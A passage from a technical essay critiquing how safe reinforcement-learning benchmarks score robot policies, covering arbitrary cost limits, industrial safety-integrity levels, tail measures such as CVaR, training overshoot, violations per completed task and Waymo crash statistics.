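| Plain TRPO | 36.60 | 55.58 | Fails | Fails | 1st |

Each policy comes first at one of the three limits. The step from 25 to 30 adds 18 seconds of violation per hour, and it changes the winner to a policy with a 45% higher return. The two Lagrangian policies differ by fewer than four violations per episode, and RCPO's own cost varied by about 13 either way, so even the verdict at 25 is fragile. (An algorithm aiming for 30 would have trained differently from the start, so the table shows only how the verdict on finished policies depends on the limit.)

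Kwon and colleagues report an even closer case. On the Goal task, an algorithm called OffTRC averaged a return of 16.1 and a cost of 25.25, while PPO with a Lagrangian penalty averaged a return of 1.55 and a cost of 14.56. OffTRC's return was about ten times as high, but it exceeds the limit of 25 by a quarter of a violation and fails. At a limit of 26, it would pass and rank first of the two. Nobody could defend choosing one limit over the other on safety grounds, because nobody derived either number from harm.

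### When the limit is zero

A limit of zero is attractive because it needs no such defence. Zhao and colleagues chose it because they aimed for zero violations. They tested seven safe learning methods, and the standard ones, including CPO and the Lagrangian methods, rarely reached zero. Methods that pass each action through a separate correcting layer sometimes cut cost further, with some loss of reward. They cut cost mainly on simple robots, and they struggled to learn safe behaviour on a four-legged one.

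The Lagrangian method has particular difficulty with a limit of zero because it lowers its penalty weight only while the average cost is below the limit. An average count can't be negative, so the weight can never fall. Another method in GUARD, TRPO-IPO, adds to its objective the logarithm of the gap between the limit and the average cost. When the limit is zero, the gap is never positive, so the logarithm is undefined. Zhao and colleagues found that TRPO-IPO performed worst in its family on both reward and safety. Part of the failure at zero may therefore come from algorithms built on the assumption that the limit is above zero, and better results may be possible on the same tasks.

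OmniSafe's results support that reading. SafeLOOP is an algorithm that learns a model of its surroundings and uses it to plan ahead. Trained with a cost limit of 1 on the level 1 task where the Point robot drives to goals, it averaged 0.04 violations per episode and a return of 22.94. TRPO with a Lagrangian penalty, trained with a limit of 25, averaged 22.98 violations and a return of 18.51. SafeLOOP had no obvious advantage to begin with, because its unconstrained version scored about the same as plain PPO on both return and cost. On this task at least, a robot can do useful work with a limit far below 25.

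### Scores of exactly 25.00

Some entries in OmniSafe's tables show an average cost of exactly 25.00 because of a stopping rule. Ji and colleagues explain in a footnote that the algorithms behind these entries end an episode when its cost passes the set range.

If no episode can go above 25 and the average is exactly 25.00, every episode must have reached 25. Such a policy complies with the limit, but only the stopping rule prevented more violations. The score also doesn't show how quickly the violations happened. A robot that drove straight into a hazard circle and stayed there could finish its episode in half a second, with a violation at every step, and score the same as one that spread 25 violations over 20 seconds.

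### How engineers set a tolerable rate

Safety engineers also accept a failure rate above zero, but they derive the tolerable rate from the harm. For machinery, most of this work follows two standards. IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions, and ISO 13849 covers the safety-related parts of machine controls. One example of a safety function is a light curtain that stops a robot arm when a person reaches in. A dangerous failure is a fault that would stop this function from working, so the arm would keep moving.

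Both standards sort safety functions into bands by their average number of dangerous failures per hour. IEC 61508 calls the bands safety integrity levels (SIL), and ISO 13849 calls them performance levels (PL). The figures below apply to functions that operate often or continuously.

| Dangerous failures per hour | IEC 61508 | ISO 13849 |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | – | PL a |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | SIL 1 | PL b |
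| 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | SIL 1 | PL c |
| 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | SIL 2 | PL d |
| 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | SIL 3 | PL e |
| 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | SIL 4 | – |

To choose a band, an engineer starts with the injury and works backwards. Suppose a company will tolerate one serious hand injury in 10,000 years of operating a robot arm, and the arm runs for 2,000 hours a year. The tolerable injury rate is then 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. If somebody is within reach 10% of the time, and half of those people would get clear when the arm failed to stop, the highest tolerable rate of dangerous failures is

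$$r_{\max} = \frac{5 \times 10^{-8}}{0.1 \times 0.5} = 10^{-6}\ \text{per hour}.$$

The light curtain has to do better than that, which puts it in SIL 2 or PL d. In practice, engineers who use ISO 13849 often skip the arithmetic and ask whether the injury would be slight or serious, whether people are exposed seldom or often, and whether they could usually avoid the harm. A serious injury with frequent exposure requires PL d if people can usually get out of the way and PL e if they can't.

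For industrial robots, the 2011 edition of ISO 10218 required safety functions, by default, to meet PL d and to keep working after any single fault. The 2025 edition sets requirements for individual functions. At a rate of one dangerous failure per million hours, a single robot running continuously would have one about every 114 years, and a fleet of 1,000 would have one about every six weeks.

The rate of 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour and the 4,500 violations per hour that a limit of 25 allows count different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that the benchmarks are billions of times too lax. A dangerous failure is a broken safety function, whereas an unsafe step is a moment of bad behaviour by a robot whose parts may all be working. The two numbers can still be compared by how people arrive at them.

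A researcher could apply the engineers' method to the cost limit. With the same tolerable injury rate of 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, 4,500 violations an hour would be acceptable only if fewer than one in 90 billion led to a serious injury. That might be true of a wheel crossing a painted line. If one violation in a million led to such an injury, the robot could commit only one every 20 hours, or about 0.0003 per 20-second episode. These inputs are invented, but anyone who disagrees with them can replace them, which isn't possible with the limit of 25 because it comes with no inputs.

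The engineering approach also has weaknesses. Somebody still has to choose the tolerable injury rate. The three questions are coarse, so two engineers who disagree on one answer can end up a level apart, often a tenfold difference. The hourly figures describe random hardware faults, while for software the standards rely mainly on disciplined development and testing. If a neural network steers into a person while every component is working, the cause is not a random fault, so engineers can't simply assign the network to a band.

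Engineers therefore usually add a separate safety function when they can't certify a controller. For example, a monitor may cut the power when the robot moves too fast near people. The monitor then has to intervene each time the robot behaves unsafely. If the policy causes this many times an hour, there is little time to discover that the monitor is broken before it is needed.

### One limit or several

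There is a reasonable case for keeping a single limit in benchmarks. If everyone uses 25, readers can compare a new algorithm's results with older ones without rerunning anything. A shared limit also prevents researchers from picking the value at which their own method wins, which would be easy given the reversals above.

Ray and colleagues' idea of a saturation point for safety is a stronger argument, and it holds for some quantities. A motor that stays below its rated temperature, for example, gains little from running cooler. The idea is much less plausible for collisions, and it seems to conflict with their remark about equal costs and equal risk. If each violation adds the same risk, going from 25 violations to 15 reduces risk as much as going from 35 to 25. Even where a saturation point exists, finding it requires studying the hazard, and it is unlikely to be the same for vases, speeding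 and moving obstacles.

Researchers can keep the benefits of a shared limit and avoid most of its arbitrariness by training at several limits and plotting return against cost. If one algorithm's curve lies above another's throughout, the choice of limit doesn't affect the ranking. If the curves cross, readers can see where and apply their own tolerance for cost. Even two points per task are informative. In Li and colleagues' results, strict speed limits reduce return very little on the velocity tasks, while lowering the number of violations on Button reduces it a lot.

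Testing several limits takes more computing time, since each limit needs its own training runs. With six limits and ten repetitions of each, a single algorithm on a single task needs 60 runs. That would have been a serious obstacle on the older suites, but CRAX is fast enough that Tomilin and colleagues studied reward under varying limits in addition to their main results at a limit of 25. The range of limits matters as much as the number tested. A designer who works backwards from an injury rate will often need a limit far below 1, and a curve whose lowest limit is 5 or 10 can't show what the robot could still do at that level.

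## How violations are spread over training, episodes and moments

A limit of 25 applies to the average over episodes, so policies with very different patterns of violations can pass. One policy might break a rule for 25 steps in every episode. Another might finish 39 out of 40 episodes without a violation and spend all 1,000 steps of the fortieth inside a hazard circle. Both average exactly 25. The Point robot's episodes last 20 seconds, so the first policy would break the rule for half a second in every episode, and the second would break it for 20 seconds about once every 13 minutes.

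Averages also hide how violations are spread within an episode and over a training run. An episode's 25 violations may come in one stretch or far apart, and the number of violations per episode may hold steady during training or swing between extremes.

### The worst tenth of episodes

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) describes the bad end of the spread. It is the average episodic cost of the worst stated fraction of episodes. If C is the episodic cost and α is the fraction, then

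$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(C) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1} F_C^{-1}(u)\,du.$$

Here $F_C^{-1}(u)$ is the cost that a fraction u of episodes do not exceed. The integral adds up the costs in the highest fraction α of the distribution, and dividing by α turns the sum into an average. To estimate CVaR at 10% from 100 test episodes, a researcher sorts them by cost and averages the ten highest costs.

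Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give the example of a policy with a cost of 0 in 90 episodes and 100 in the other 10. Its mean cost is 10, within a limit of 25, but its CVaR at 10% is 100, four times the limit. They call a policy tail-safe if its CVaR at 10% is no higher than the limit normally applied to the mean.

Because costs are never negative, CVaR at 10% always lies between one and ten times the mean. A policy that averages 25 overall can average anywhere from 25 to 250 over its worst tenth of episodes, and the policy with one disastrous episode in 40 is at the top of that range. A mean of 2.5 or less guarantees that CVaR is at most 25.

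### The tails of trained policies

Tetteh and Fleming tested five standard algorithms on three Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks. They ran each finished policy for 100 episodes, each with a new layout, and averaged the results over training runs. In PointGoal1 and PointGoal2, the Point robot drives to goals at levels 1 and 2 of the task. PointButton1 is level 1 of the button task. SAC (Soft Actor-Critic) is a training algorithm that reuses stored experience, FOCOPS is a constrained method, and "Lag" marks a Lagrangian penalty. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

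| Algorithm | Task | Runs | Return | Mean cost | Worst tenth | Other nine tenths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lag | PointGoal1 | 3 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 40 |
| TRPO-Lag | PointGoal1 | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 40 |
| FOCOPS | PointGoal1 | 3 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 43 |
| PPO-Lag | PointGoal1 | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 36 |
| CPO | PointGoal1 | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 6 |
| TRPO-Lag | PointGoal2 | 3 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 | 58 |
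| SAC-Lag | PointGoal2 | 1 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 | 6 |
| FOCOPS | PointButton1 | 3 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 | 68 |
| TRPO-Lag | PointButton1 | 2 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 | 49 |

The worst tenth of episodes had average costs between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. SAC-Lag has almost the same mean cost on PointGoal1 and PointGoal2, but its violations are spread differently. On PointGoal1, the robot broke rules in a typical episode and did so roughly three times as much in a bad one. On PointGoal2, it committed almost no violations in most episodes but spent almost half of each bad one in violation. CPO on PointGoal1 is the most important case for the usual score, because its mean cost of 19 passes even though its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139 and accounted for about 73% of its total cost.

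CPO is also the only row that passes. The other eight exceed 25 on the mean as well, so they would fail under the standard score too, and the paper's title describes only one of the nine results. Short training may partly explain these failures, since Tetteh and Fleming trained for a million steps, while Ray and colleagues trained the same robot for ten million.

A second set of tests adds two policies that pass when judged by their mean, both on the level 1 pushing task. SAC-Lag averaged 8 violations per episode overall and 76 in its worst tenth of episodes. OQ-SAC, which Tetteh and Fleming adapted from earlier work, averaged 20 overall and 204 in its worst tenth. The average for the worst tenth can't be more than ten times the overall mean, so the slight excess must come from rounding, and practically all of OQ-SAC's violations fell in those episodes.

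These three results show that an agent can have a passing mean and still have a very bad tail. But all three agents did little or no useful work, with returns of 2.9, 0.0 and −0.1, so the results don't show how heavy the tail would be for a navigation policy that completes its task and also averages under 25. The numbers are also rough, because each tail estimate uses ten episodes per run and no result uses more than four runs.

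### Attempts to shrink the tail

If the tail is the problem, the obvious remedy is a stricter constraint. Tetteh and Fleming tried four kinds on navigation, in 38 training runs:

- A network predicted whether the robot could still avoid violations, and the policy pursued reward only where the prediction was favourable.
- The agent could see what fraction of its cost limit was left, and received a penalty in place of its reward once it had overspent.
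- A Lagrangian penalty weight responded to the bad end of the ten latest training episodes instead of to the mean.
- A network predicted the whole distribution of future cost for each action, and the policy paid a penalty for the upper part.

All four failed in the same way. As the penalty grew, return fell towards zero, while the worst tenth on PointGoal1 stayed above about 130 and often rose. On PointButton1, where two of the four were repeated, the worst tenth stayed between 200 and 420. Evidently, an agent that gives up on its task can still spend whole episodes in the wrong place.

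OQ-SAC did much better on locomotion. It was tail-safe in every run on three of the four velocity tasks and in four of five runs on the fourth, where the remaining run reached 28.3. On HalfCheetah, it averaged a return of 2,868 with no violations in testing, while SAC-Lag averaged a cost of 308 with a worst tenth of 597. A worst tenth of zero did not require a special algorithm. SAC-Lag also achieved it on HalfCheetah when Tetteh and Fleming trained it with a limit of 10 instead of 25, though its return was only 1,693 and they ran it once.

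Their explanation is that an algorithm can control the tail of the cost distribution when episodes that are both safe and productive are already common. One SAC-Lag policy on HalfCheetah produced two distinct clusters of episodes, one with low costs and one with costs above 250 (85 of 200 episodes), so the algorithm had examples of good behaviour to learn from. On PointButton1, only 7% of OQ-SAC's episodes combined a cost within the limit with a high return. The HalfCheetah runner can stay safe by holding a steady speed below its threshold, but the PointButton1 robot has to find a new way round the obstacles in every layout.

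That account is plausible but untested, as Tetteh and Fleming acknowledge, because all the successes were on locomotion tasks and all the failures were on navigation tasks. They did vary the number of hazard circles on PointGoal1, testing each number once. With one, four and eight circles, return stayed near 27 while the figure for the worst tenth rose from 41 to 82 and then 177, and tail safety failed even with one circle.

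Their standard of tail safety also keeps the limit of 25, which is no more based on harm for the worst tenth than for the mean.

### How often and by how much

CVaR is still an average, so it combines how many episodes go over the limit with how far over they go. The hazard-count test happens to separate the two. With one circle, ten episodes in 100 were over-limit and averaged a cost of 41. With two circles, only six were over-limit, but the CVaR of 116 implies that those six averaged at least 177. Judged by how often it broke the limit, the two-circle policy was the safer one. (It also had a return of −0.4, so it achieved nothing.)

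Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, report frequency and size separately. They are a different group from the one behind Safe CoR. Their agents no longer change their network weights when they meet a new task, and adapt instead by reading the record of their own earlier episodes. Each trial has its own cost limit B, drawn at random, so a single mean cost cannot show whether an agent kept to its limits. They use the identity

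$$\mathbb{E}[\max(0, C-B)] = \Pr(C>B)\;\mathbb{E}[C-B \mid C>B].$$

The left side is the average excess over all episodes, counting compliant ones as zero. The right side has the share of episodes that exceed the limit and the average amount by which they exceed it.

Safe AD, one of the two methods compared, is a network trained to imitate a teacher's recorded behaviour. The other, A-Lag, penalises actions with high predicted cost, and the penalty grows after an episode that exceeds the limit and shrinks after one that doesn't. On the two velocity tasks, episodes lasted 200 steps and limits ranged from 0 to 15.

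| Task and method | Over-limit episodes | Average excess when over | Average excess, all episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, A-Lag | 18.4% | about 12 | 2.2 |
| Ant, Safe AD | 35.6% | about 6 | 2.2 |
| HalfCheetah, A-Lag | 15.8% | about 13 | 2.0 |
| HalfCheetah, Safe AD | 12.3% | about 20 | 2.5 |

On Ant, a four-legged walker, both methods had the same average excess, but A-Lag broke the limit half as often and by twice as much when it did. On HalfCheetah, A-Lag broke the limit more often but by less. Its mean cost there was also lower, so a reader who saw only the mean would have missed the more frequent violations.

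In Ant, A-Lag's penalty made breaches rarer but larger. With the penalty off, 21.0% of episodes went over the limit, by about 7 on average. With it on, fewer went over, but by about 12 on average, and the average excess across all episodes rose from 1.56 to 2.23. The penalty would therefore suit an operator whose robot shuts down at any breach, but not one who pays for every unit of excess. In the other three environments, frequency and average excess moved together.

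### Runs of unsafe steps

Even the full list of episodic costs leaves out when the violations happened within each episode. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, illustrate this with a simple environment, Circle2D, where the agent earns reward by getting close to the centre of a circle, but most of the circle is forbidden. They show two paths with similar total cost. The agent stays inside the forbidden zone for 8 steps in a row on one path, while on the other it touches the edge repeatedly but never stays longer than 3 steps.

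To capture the difference they propose the expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC), which a researcher computes in five steps:

1. Choose a part of training, such as the first third.
2. For each episode in that part, find the longest unbroken run of violations and divide it by the length of the episode.
3. For each batch of episodes that the algorithm collects together, keep only the highest of these values.
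4. Keep only the worst stated fraction of batches, which in their results is the worst tenth.
5. Average what remains.

A full Circle2D episode lasts 50 steps, so a run of 8 scores 0.16 and a run of 3 scores 0.06.

At the hardest level of Circle2D, CPO and WCSAC, an algorithm that trains against CVaR instead of the mean, had the same cost rate of 0.11 over training. In the last third of training, CPO's EMCC was 0.20 and WCSAC's was 0.50, equivalent to runs of 10 and 25 steps. The real gap may be larger, because CPO collected ten episodes per batch and WCSAC only one. The highest of ten values tends to exceed a single value, which raises CPO's EMCC.

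For the same reason, many of the paper's other comparisons are hard to interpret. On PointGoal1, for example, TRPO-Lag scored 0.39 late in training and SAC-Lag scored 0.10, though their cost rates were nearly equal. But TRPO-Lag's score again comes from the worst of ten episodes. Dividing each run by the length of its episode does not correct for this.

An agent can also have a low EMCC while persistently breaking the rules. On the three Circle2D levels where the agent can enter the forbidden zone, TRPO-Lag learned to cross it by the shortest route. At the two hardest levels it committed nine violations per episode, against a limit of five. Its runs of violations were short only because the crossing was short, and its late EMCC of about 0.19 was the lowest in the comparison. Eckel and colleagues note this and recommend reading EMCC together with the cost curve.

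### Whether bunched violations are worse

Under EMCC, a long run of violations counts as worse than several short ones. The contact limits for industrial robots partly support this because, for most body regions, they become stricter after half a second of contact, or 25 steps for the Point robot. A run of 25 violations could therefore represent a person pinned against a wall, to whom the stricter limit applies. But 25 isolated violations could be 25 separate collisions, which most people would find worse than a robot leaning on them for half a second. Researchers need to know the number of runs as well as the length of the longest.

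For quantities that add up, such as battery use, it makes no difference how the use is spread over time. Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a summed budget suits such quantities, but that many machines have limits that apply at every moment, such as the torque on a joint. Low torque a minute ago does not make overloading the joint now any safer. They propose constraining the probability of survival instead. In their main version, after a violation of size c, the episode continues with probability $e^{-\lambda c}$, where λ sets how dangerous violations are.

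This can reverse the ranking that CVaR gives. When λ is 0.04, of the two policies that average 25 violations, the one with 25 in every episode survives an episode with probability $e^{-1}$, or 37%. The one with 39 clean episodes out of 40 survives 97.5% of the time. The second policy is ten times worse by CVaR but far better by survival, because a robot can wreck itself only once per episode. Milosevic and colleagues prove that, in general, the survival probability can stay fixed while average cost grows without bound. They also stress that the "failure" in their model is a modelling device and need not match any physical breakdown.

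A designer has to know how harm builds up before deciding which spread of violations is preferable. Some harm gets worse with time, like a crushed hand, and some doesn't, like a broken vase. Benchmark costs don't show which kind a violation resembles.

### Violations during training

Violations are also spread across the episodes of a training run, and whether this matters depends on where the robot trains. A safety claim about a robot trained in a simulator concerns only the final policy, but a robot that learns on real hardware commits real violations while learning. Ray and colleagues trained the Point robot for ten million steps. At exactly the permitted cost rate of 0.025, that training would include 250,000 violations, or 83 minutes of violation in about 56 hours of driving.

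As they concede, a steady run and an unstable one can have the same cost rate, and a very long run can average away a bad start. Tomilin and colleagues add a measure of overshoot in CRAX. If $\hat{C}(t)$ is the average episodic cost after t steps of training, which runs from $T_0$ to $T_1$, and d is the limit, their measure is

$$\frac{1}{d\,(T_1-T_0)}\int_{T_0}^{T_1}\max\big(\hat{C}(t)-d,\;0\big)\,dt.$$

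The measure is zero if the average cost never exceeds the limit. A value of 0.5 means the excess, averaged over training, was half the limit. The three imaginary runs below have 1,000-step episodes, a limit of 25 and the same cost rate.

| Average episodic cost during training | Cost rate | Overshoot | Final policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 throughout | 0.025 | 0 | 25 |
| Half the time 0, half the time 50 | 0.025 | 0.5 | 0 or 50, depending on when training stops |
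| 250 for the first tenth, then 0 | 0.025 | 0.9 | 0 |

The run with the worst overshoot ends with the policy that commits the fewest violations. Somebody training in a simulator should prefer it to the other two runs, but on a physical robot the first tenth of training might destroy the machine.

Real training runs differ in similar ways. Tomilin and colleagues measured overshoot for four algorithms on the eight easiest CRAX tasks. PPO with a Lagrangian penalty and a variant called PPOPID had similar results at the end of training, but PPOPID overshot less on every task where either went over the limit. PPOPID sets the penalty weight with a controller that also takes account of how long the cost has been off target and how fast it is changing.

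On the task where a humanoid must run below a speed limit, all four algorithms finished within the limit, but three had exceeded it during training. The fourth, FOCOPS, barely learned to run. P3O's average excess was larger than the limit, although its final policy averaged only 19.3. P3O also learned faster than both Lagrangian methods on five of the eight tasks, which suggests that some of the violations helped it learn faster.

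Some violations during training may be unavoidable. Ray and colleagues point out that algorithms which don't store past experience must keep committing violations to learn from them.

CRAX's overshoot is based on averages. Tomilin and colleagues log the cost once every million steps, an interval that covers hundreds of episodes or more on most tasks. A few episodes with very high costs among many good ones can therefore leave the average cost below the limit and the overshoot at zero.

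### Constraints on the tail already exist

Defenders of the constrained approach can reply that none of this is a fault of the formalism. As Ray and colleagues note, it also allows limits on CVaR and chance constraints of the form

$$\Pr\left(\sum_t c_t \ge c_{\max}\right) \le \delta.$$

Under this constraint, an episode may reach a cost of $c_{\max}$ with probability at most δ. For instance, a designer could require that no more than one episode in 1,000 reaches a cost of 100. Algorithms for such constraints have existed for years.

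The reply is mathematically correct, but training against the tail doesn't guarantee low costs in the worst episodes. Tetteh and Fleming trained their own version of WCSAC against the worst tenth of episodes, with a cost limit of 25. The measured cost for that tenth was 0 on HalfCheetah, 34 on Walker2d and 180 on Hopper. One difficulty is that the algorithm uses a prediction of future cost at each state that gives less weight to later costs, whereas the test adds up all the costs in an episode at full weight. Their version also assumes that future costs follow a bell curve, which would fit two separate clusters of episodes badly.

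Researchers therefore have to measure the tail after training, and they seldom publish the results. Tetteh and Fleming describe SL-SAC, a 2026 method that uses CVaR to set its penalty but whose main results give only mean cost. They found one earlier paper with tail figures for Safety-Gymnasium navigation, which covered the worst half and worst quarter of episodes on shortened tasks. Eckel and colleagues also report the worst half. In their tests on PointGoal1, CPO's mean cost was 42.6 and its worst half of episodes averaged 85.2, exactly double, so the other half contained no violations. Tomilin and colleagues list CRAX's reliance on expected cumulative cost as one of its limitations.

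A decent reason to rank algorithms by the mean is that a small test estimates it much more precisely than the tail. Measuring the tail also requires a somewhat arbitrary choice of what fraction of the worst episodes to average. For the policy with one disastrous episode in 40, the worst half averages 50, the worst tenth 250 and the worst hundredth 1,000.

Papers that published the cost of each test episode would not have to choose between summary statistics. Tomilin and colleagues already run 128 test episodes for each final policy, so they would only need to add a list of 128 numbers per policy. Readers could use that list to calculate CVaR at any fraction the sample can support and, for any limit, the share of episodes that exceed it and by how much. Reporting run lengths would take one more number per episode.

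## Violations per what: exposure, useful work and baselines

These measures of spread do not show what the robot achieved while it committed violations. Engineers compare accident records by dividing the number of events by exposure, the amount of activity measured in units such as hours, kilometres or completed tasks. The benchmarks count violations per unit of time. A Safety Gym episode lasts 1,000 steps however many goals the robot reaches, so an agent can lower its count by doing the task more carefully or by doing less of it.

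### Robots that pass without working

Safety Gym's results seem to include an example. Ray and colleagues averaged scores over the six environments for Doggo, the four-legged robot. PPO with a Lagrangian penalty had 2.1% of plain PPO's excess cost, but its return was 0.0 as a fraction of PPO's. CPO kept 55% of PPO's return and exceeded the limit by slightly more than PPO did. Under the ranking rule, a Doggo that never leaves its starting point ranks above one that reaches every goal with an average of 26 violations. Ray and colleagues wrote that the constrained algorithms struggled to learn safe locomotion, and called for better ones.

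Ji and colleagues found the same thing four years later on DoggoGoal1, where Doggo walks to goals at level 1. The costs below are in violations per episode, converted from fractions of the limit.

| Algorithm | Return (PPO = 1) | Average episodic cost |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 1.00 | 57 |
| CPO | 0.30 | 12.5 |
| TRPO-Lag | 0.18 | 17 |
| PPO-Lag | 0.05 | 0 |
| CPPO-PID | 0.00 | 0 |
| PCPO | 0.00 | 0 |
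| CUP | 0.00 | 22.5 |

All six constrained algorithms shown here pass. CUP's policy achieved nothing and still broke the rules 22.5 times per episode.

The idle policies do not rank first on DoggoGoal1, because CPO also stays within the limit and has a higher return. But the scoring rule only guards against idle policies when a competitor both stays within the limit and does useful work. On DoggoButton1, six of the eight constrained algorithms stayed within the limit, and the rule treats the best of the six as optimal even though its return was 2% of PPO's.

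### Fewer crashes or less driving

Tetteh and Fleming (2026) looked for this problem in their own results in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*. They trained cars in the MetaDrive simulator with PPO-Lag, and then with a version that also used CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a description. In the second version, the car received a bonus when its surroundings resembled descriptions of good driving. On the hardest level, which has the densest traffic and the largest map, the share of episodes with a cost above 100 fell from 31.6% with PPO-Lag alone to 19.4% with CLIP added.

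But 28.6% of the new method's episodes on that level had zero cost and a return below 20, compared with 5.2% for PPO-Lag. If we exclude these from each method's 500 test episodes as a rough correction, the share with a cost above 100 is 33.3% for PPO-Lag (158 of 474) and 27.2% for the new method (97 of 357). This halves the improvement to about 6 points, which is less than the 8-point difference between two sets of runs of the same method with the same settings.

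Tetteh and Fleming also report a correlation of −0.995 between average return and average cost over 36 runs, and suggest that lower cost may reflect less movement. The correlation is weak evidence for that, because runs with lower cost had higher returns, whereas idle cars would normally earn less. Average returns were negative for both methods at every level, between −307 and −845. At each level, the method with the higher cost had a lower return, by about 4 to 5.5 points for each extra unit of cost. This would happen if the reward already deducted points for collisions. In that case, a parked car that scored zero on return and cost would beat both methods' averages, and a reader could not use return to detect idleness.

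Their tests on a simulated racetrack are clearer. In 1,000 test episodes, no car finished even one of the track's seven stages. Across six groups of policies, average cost correlated with distance travelled at +0.978. Much of that correlation comes from two groups that drove further. The other four covered similar distances, but their costs differed by a factor of 2.5, so distance doesn't fully explain cost.

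The racetrack runs also show how a training bonus can hide inactivity. One set of policies averaged a return of 31.8 late in training, but only 0.06 in tests that counted just the task's own reward.

### Counting per completed task

The choice of exposure measure can reverse a ranking. Suppose two robots deliver parcels in 20-second episodes of 1,000 steps, with a cost limit of 25.

| | Robot A | Robot B |
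|---|---|---|
| Violations per episode | 20 | 5 |
| Deliveries per episode | 10 | 1 |
| Violations per hour | 3,600 | 900 |
| Violations per delivery | 2 | 5 |
| Time to make 1,000 deliveries | 33 minutes | 5 hours 33 minutes |
| Violations in 1,000 deliveries | 2,000 | 5,000 |

Both robots pass. Robot B looks four times as safe as robot A per step or per hour, but it is two and a half times as dangerous per delivery. The people beside the robots should prefer B if the robots run all day regardless of demand, but A if the building needs 1,000 deliveries and the robot then switches off.

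Published results contain a similar reversal. In *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026) study robots that must reach a target without entering unsafe areas, at the lowest running cost. On their PointGoal task, cost measures control effort, or how hard the robot drives its motors, rather than the number of violations. They warn that two of the methods they compared, Sauté and CPPO, often kept cost low by staying in safe but unproductive places instead of finishing the task.

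They give the average cost of successful attempts, failed attempts and all attempts, so the share that succeeded is

$$w = \frac{C_{\text{failed}} - C_{\text{all}}}{C_{\text{failed}} - C_{\text{successful}}}.$$

For RAPCPO, the paper's own method, this gives 79%, which agrees with the reported 78.5%. Dividing the average cost of all attempts by w gives the cost per completed task.

| Method on PointGoal | Cost per attempt | Implied success rate | Cost per completed task |
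|---|---|---|---|
| RAPCPO | 62 | 79% | 78 |
| Sauté | 74 | 39% | 187 |
| CPPO | 97 | 45% | 218 |
| RC-PPO | 108 | 76% | 143 |
| RESPO | 133 | 80% | 165 |

Sauté and CPPO rank second and third per attempt, but fourth and fifth per completed task. RESPO's safety cost is nearly twice Sauté's per attempt but lower than Sauté's per completed task.

Measuring violations per task is also imperfect because an agent can skip difficult tasks, just as a robot scored per kilometre can add harmless distance in an empty corridor. Dividing by return is worse because return can be zero or negative. Ji and colleagues compare software implementations by dividing average return by average cost, but this ratio is undefined for a policy with no return and no cost.

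Researchers can avoid choosing a single denominator by publishing the number of violations along with the running time, the distance traveled and the number of completed tasks. In the Goal tasks, counting completions would take little effort because the simulator already detects when the robot reaches a goal so that it can place the next one.

### How driverless cars are counted

Road safety researchers usually count crashes per mile, so time spent parked doesn't count as evidence of safety. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, publishes its crashes per million miles driven without a human driver, regardless of fault. The table covers 220.6 million miles up to March 2026. The crash counts are calculated from the published rates and reductions, and the 95% intervals are calculated from those counts with a Poisson model, treating the human benchmark as exact.

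| Severity | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Waymo crashes | Expected at human rate | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.71 | 3.91 | about 156 | about 863 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.30 | 1.68 | about 66 | about 371 | 82% (77–86%) |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.23 | about 3 | about 50 | 94% (82–99%) |

Waymo has since passed 270 million miles and reports 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, 86% fewer involving cyclists and 82% fewer involving motorcyclists (Waymo, 2026). A peer-reviewed study of the first 56 million miles found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*.

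Waymo's analysts build the human benchmark in three steps:

1. They take police-reported crashes and total mileage from the counties where Waymo operates, and keep only passenger vehicles on the types of road its cars use. This excludes freeways.
2. They weight the human crash rate in each area by how much Waymo drives there, because some districts are more dangerous than others.
3. They correct the rate of injury crashes for the estimated 32% that nobody reports to the police.

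The third step restores the missing 32% by dividing the reported rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 73% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't apply the correction to the other two rows, which probably makes its cars look slightly worse in those comparisons than they should.

Waymo also separates crashes by severity. Excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, 41% of the collisions it had to report to the federal regulator changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mile per hour. In June 2025, Waymo changed its public figures to focus on the most severe outcomes (Waymo, 2025).

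### Where the driving evidence is thin

The 94% reduction in serious crashes is based on about three events. Waymo groups deaths with serious injuries, so the table gives no separate estimate for deaths. Showing a low death rate takes far more driving than showing a low injury rate. The evidence for single cities can be even weaker. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Atlanta, but it had driven only 5.4 million miles there. At the human rate, that distance would produce 1.2 such crashes on average, and none 29% of the time.

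Early estimates can also change a lot. In *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues found 0.41 injury crashes per million miles over the first 7.14 million miles, or about three crashes in total. The later figure of 0.71 is much higher, but chance alone could explain the difference, and the mix of cities has also changed.

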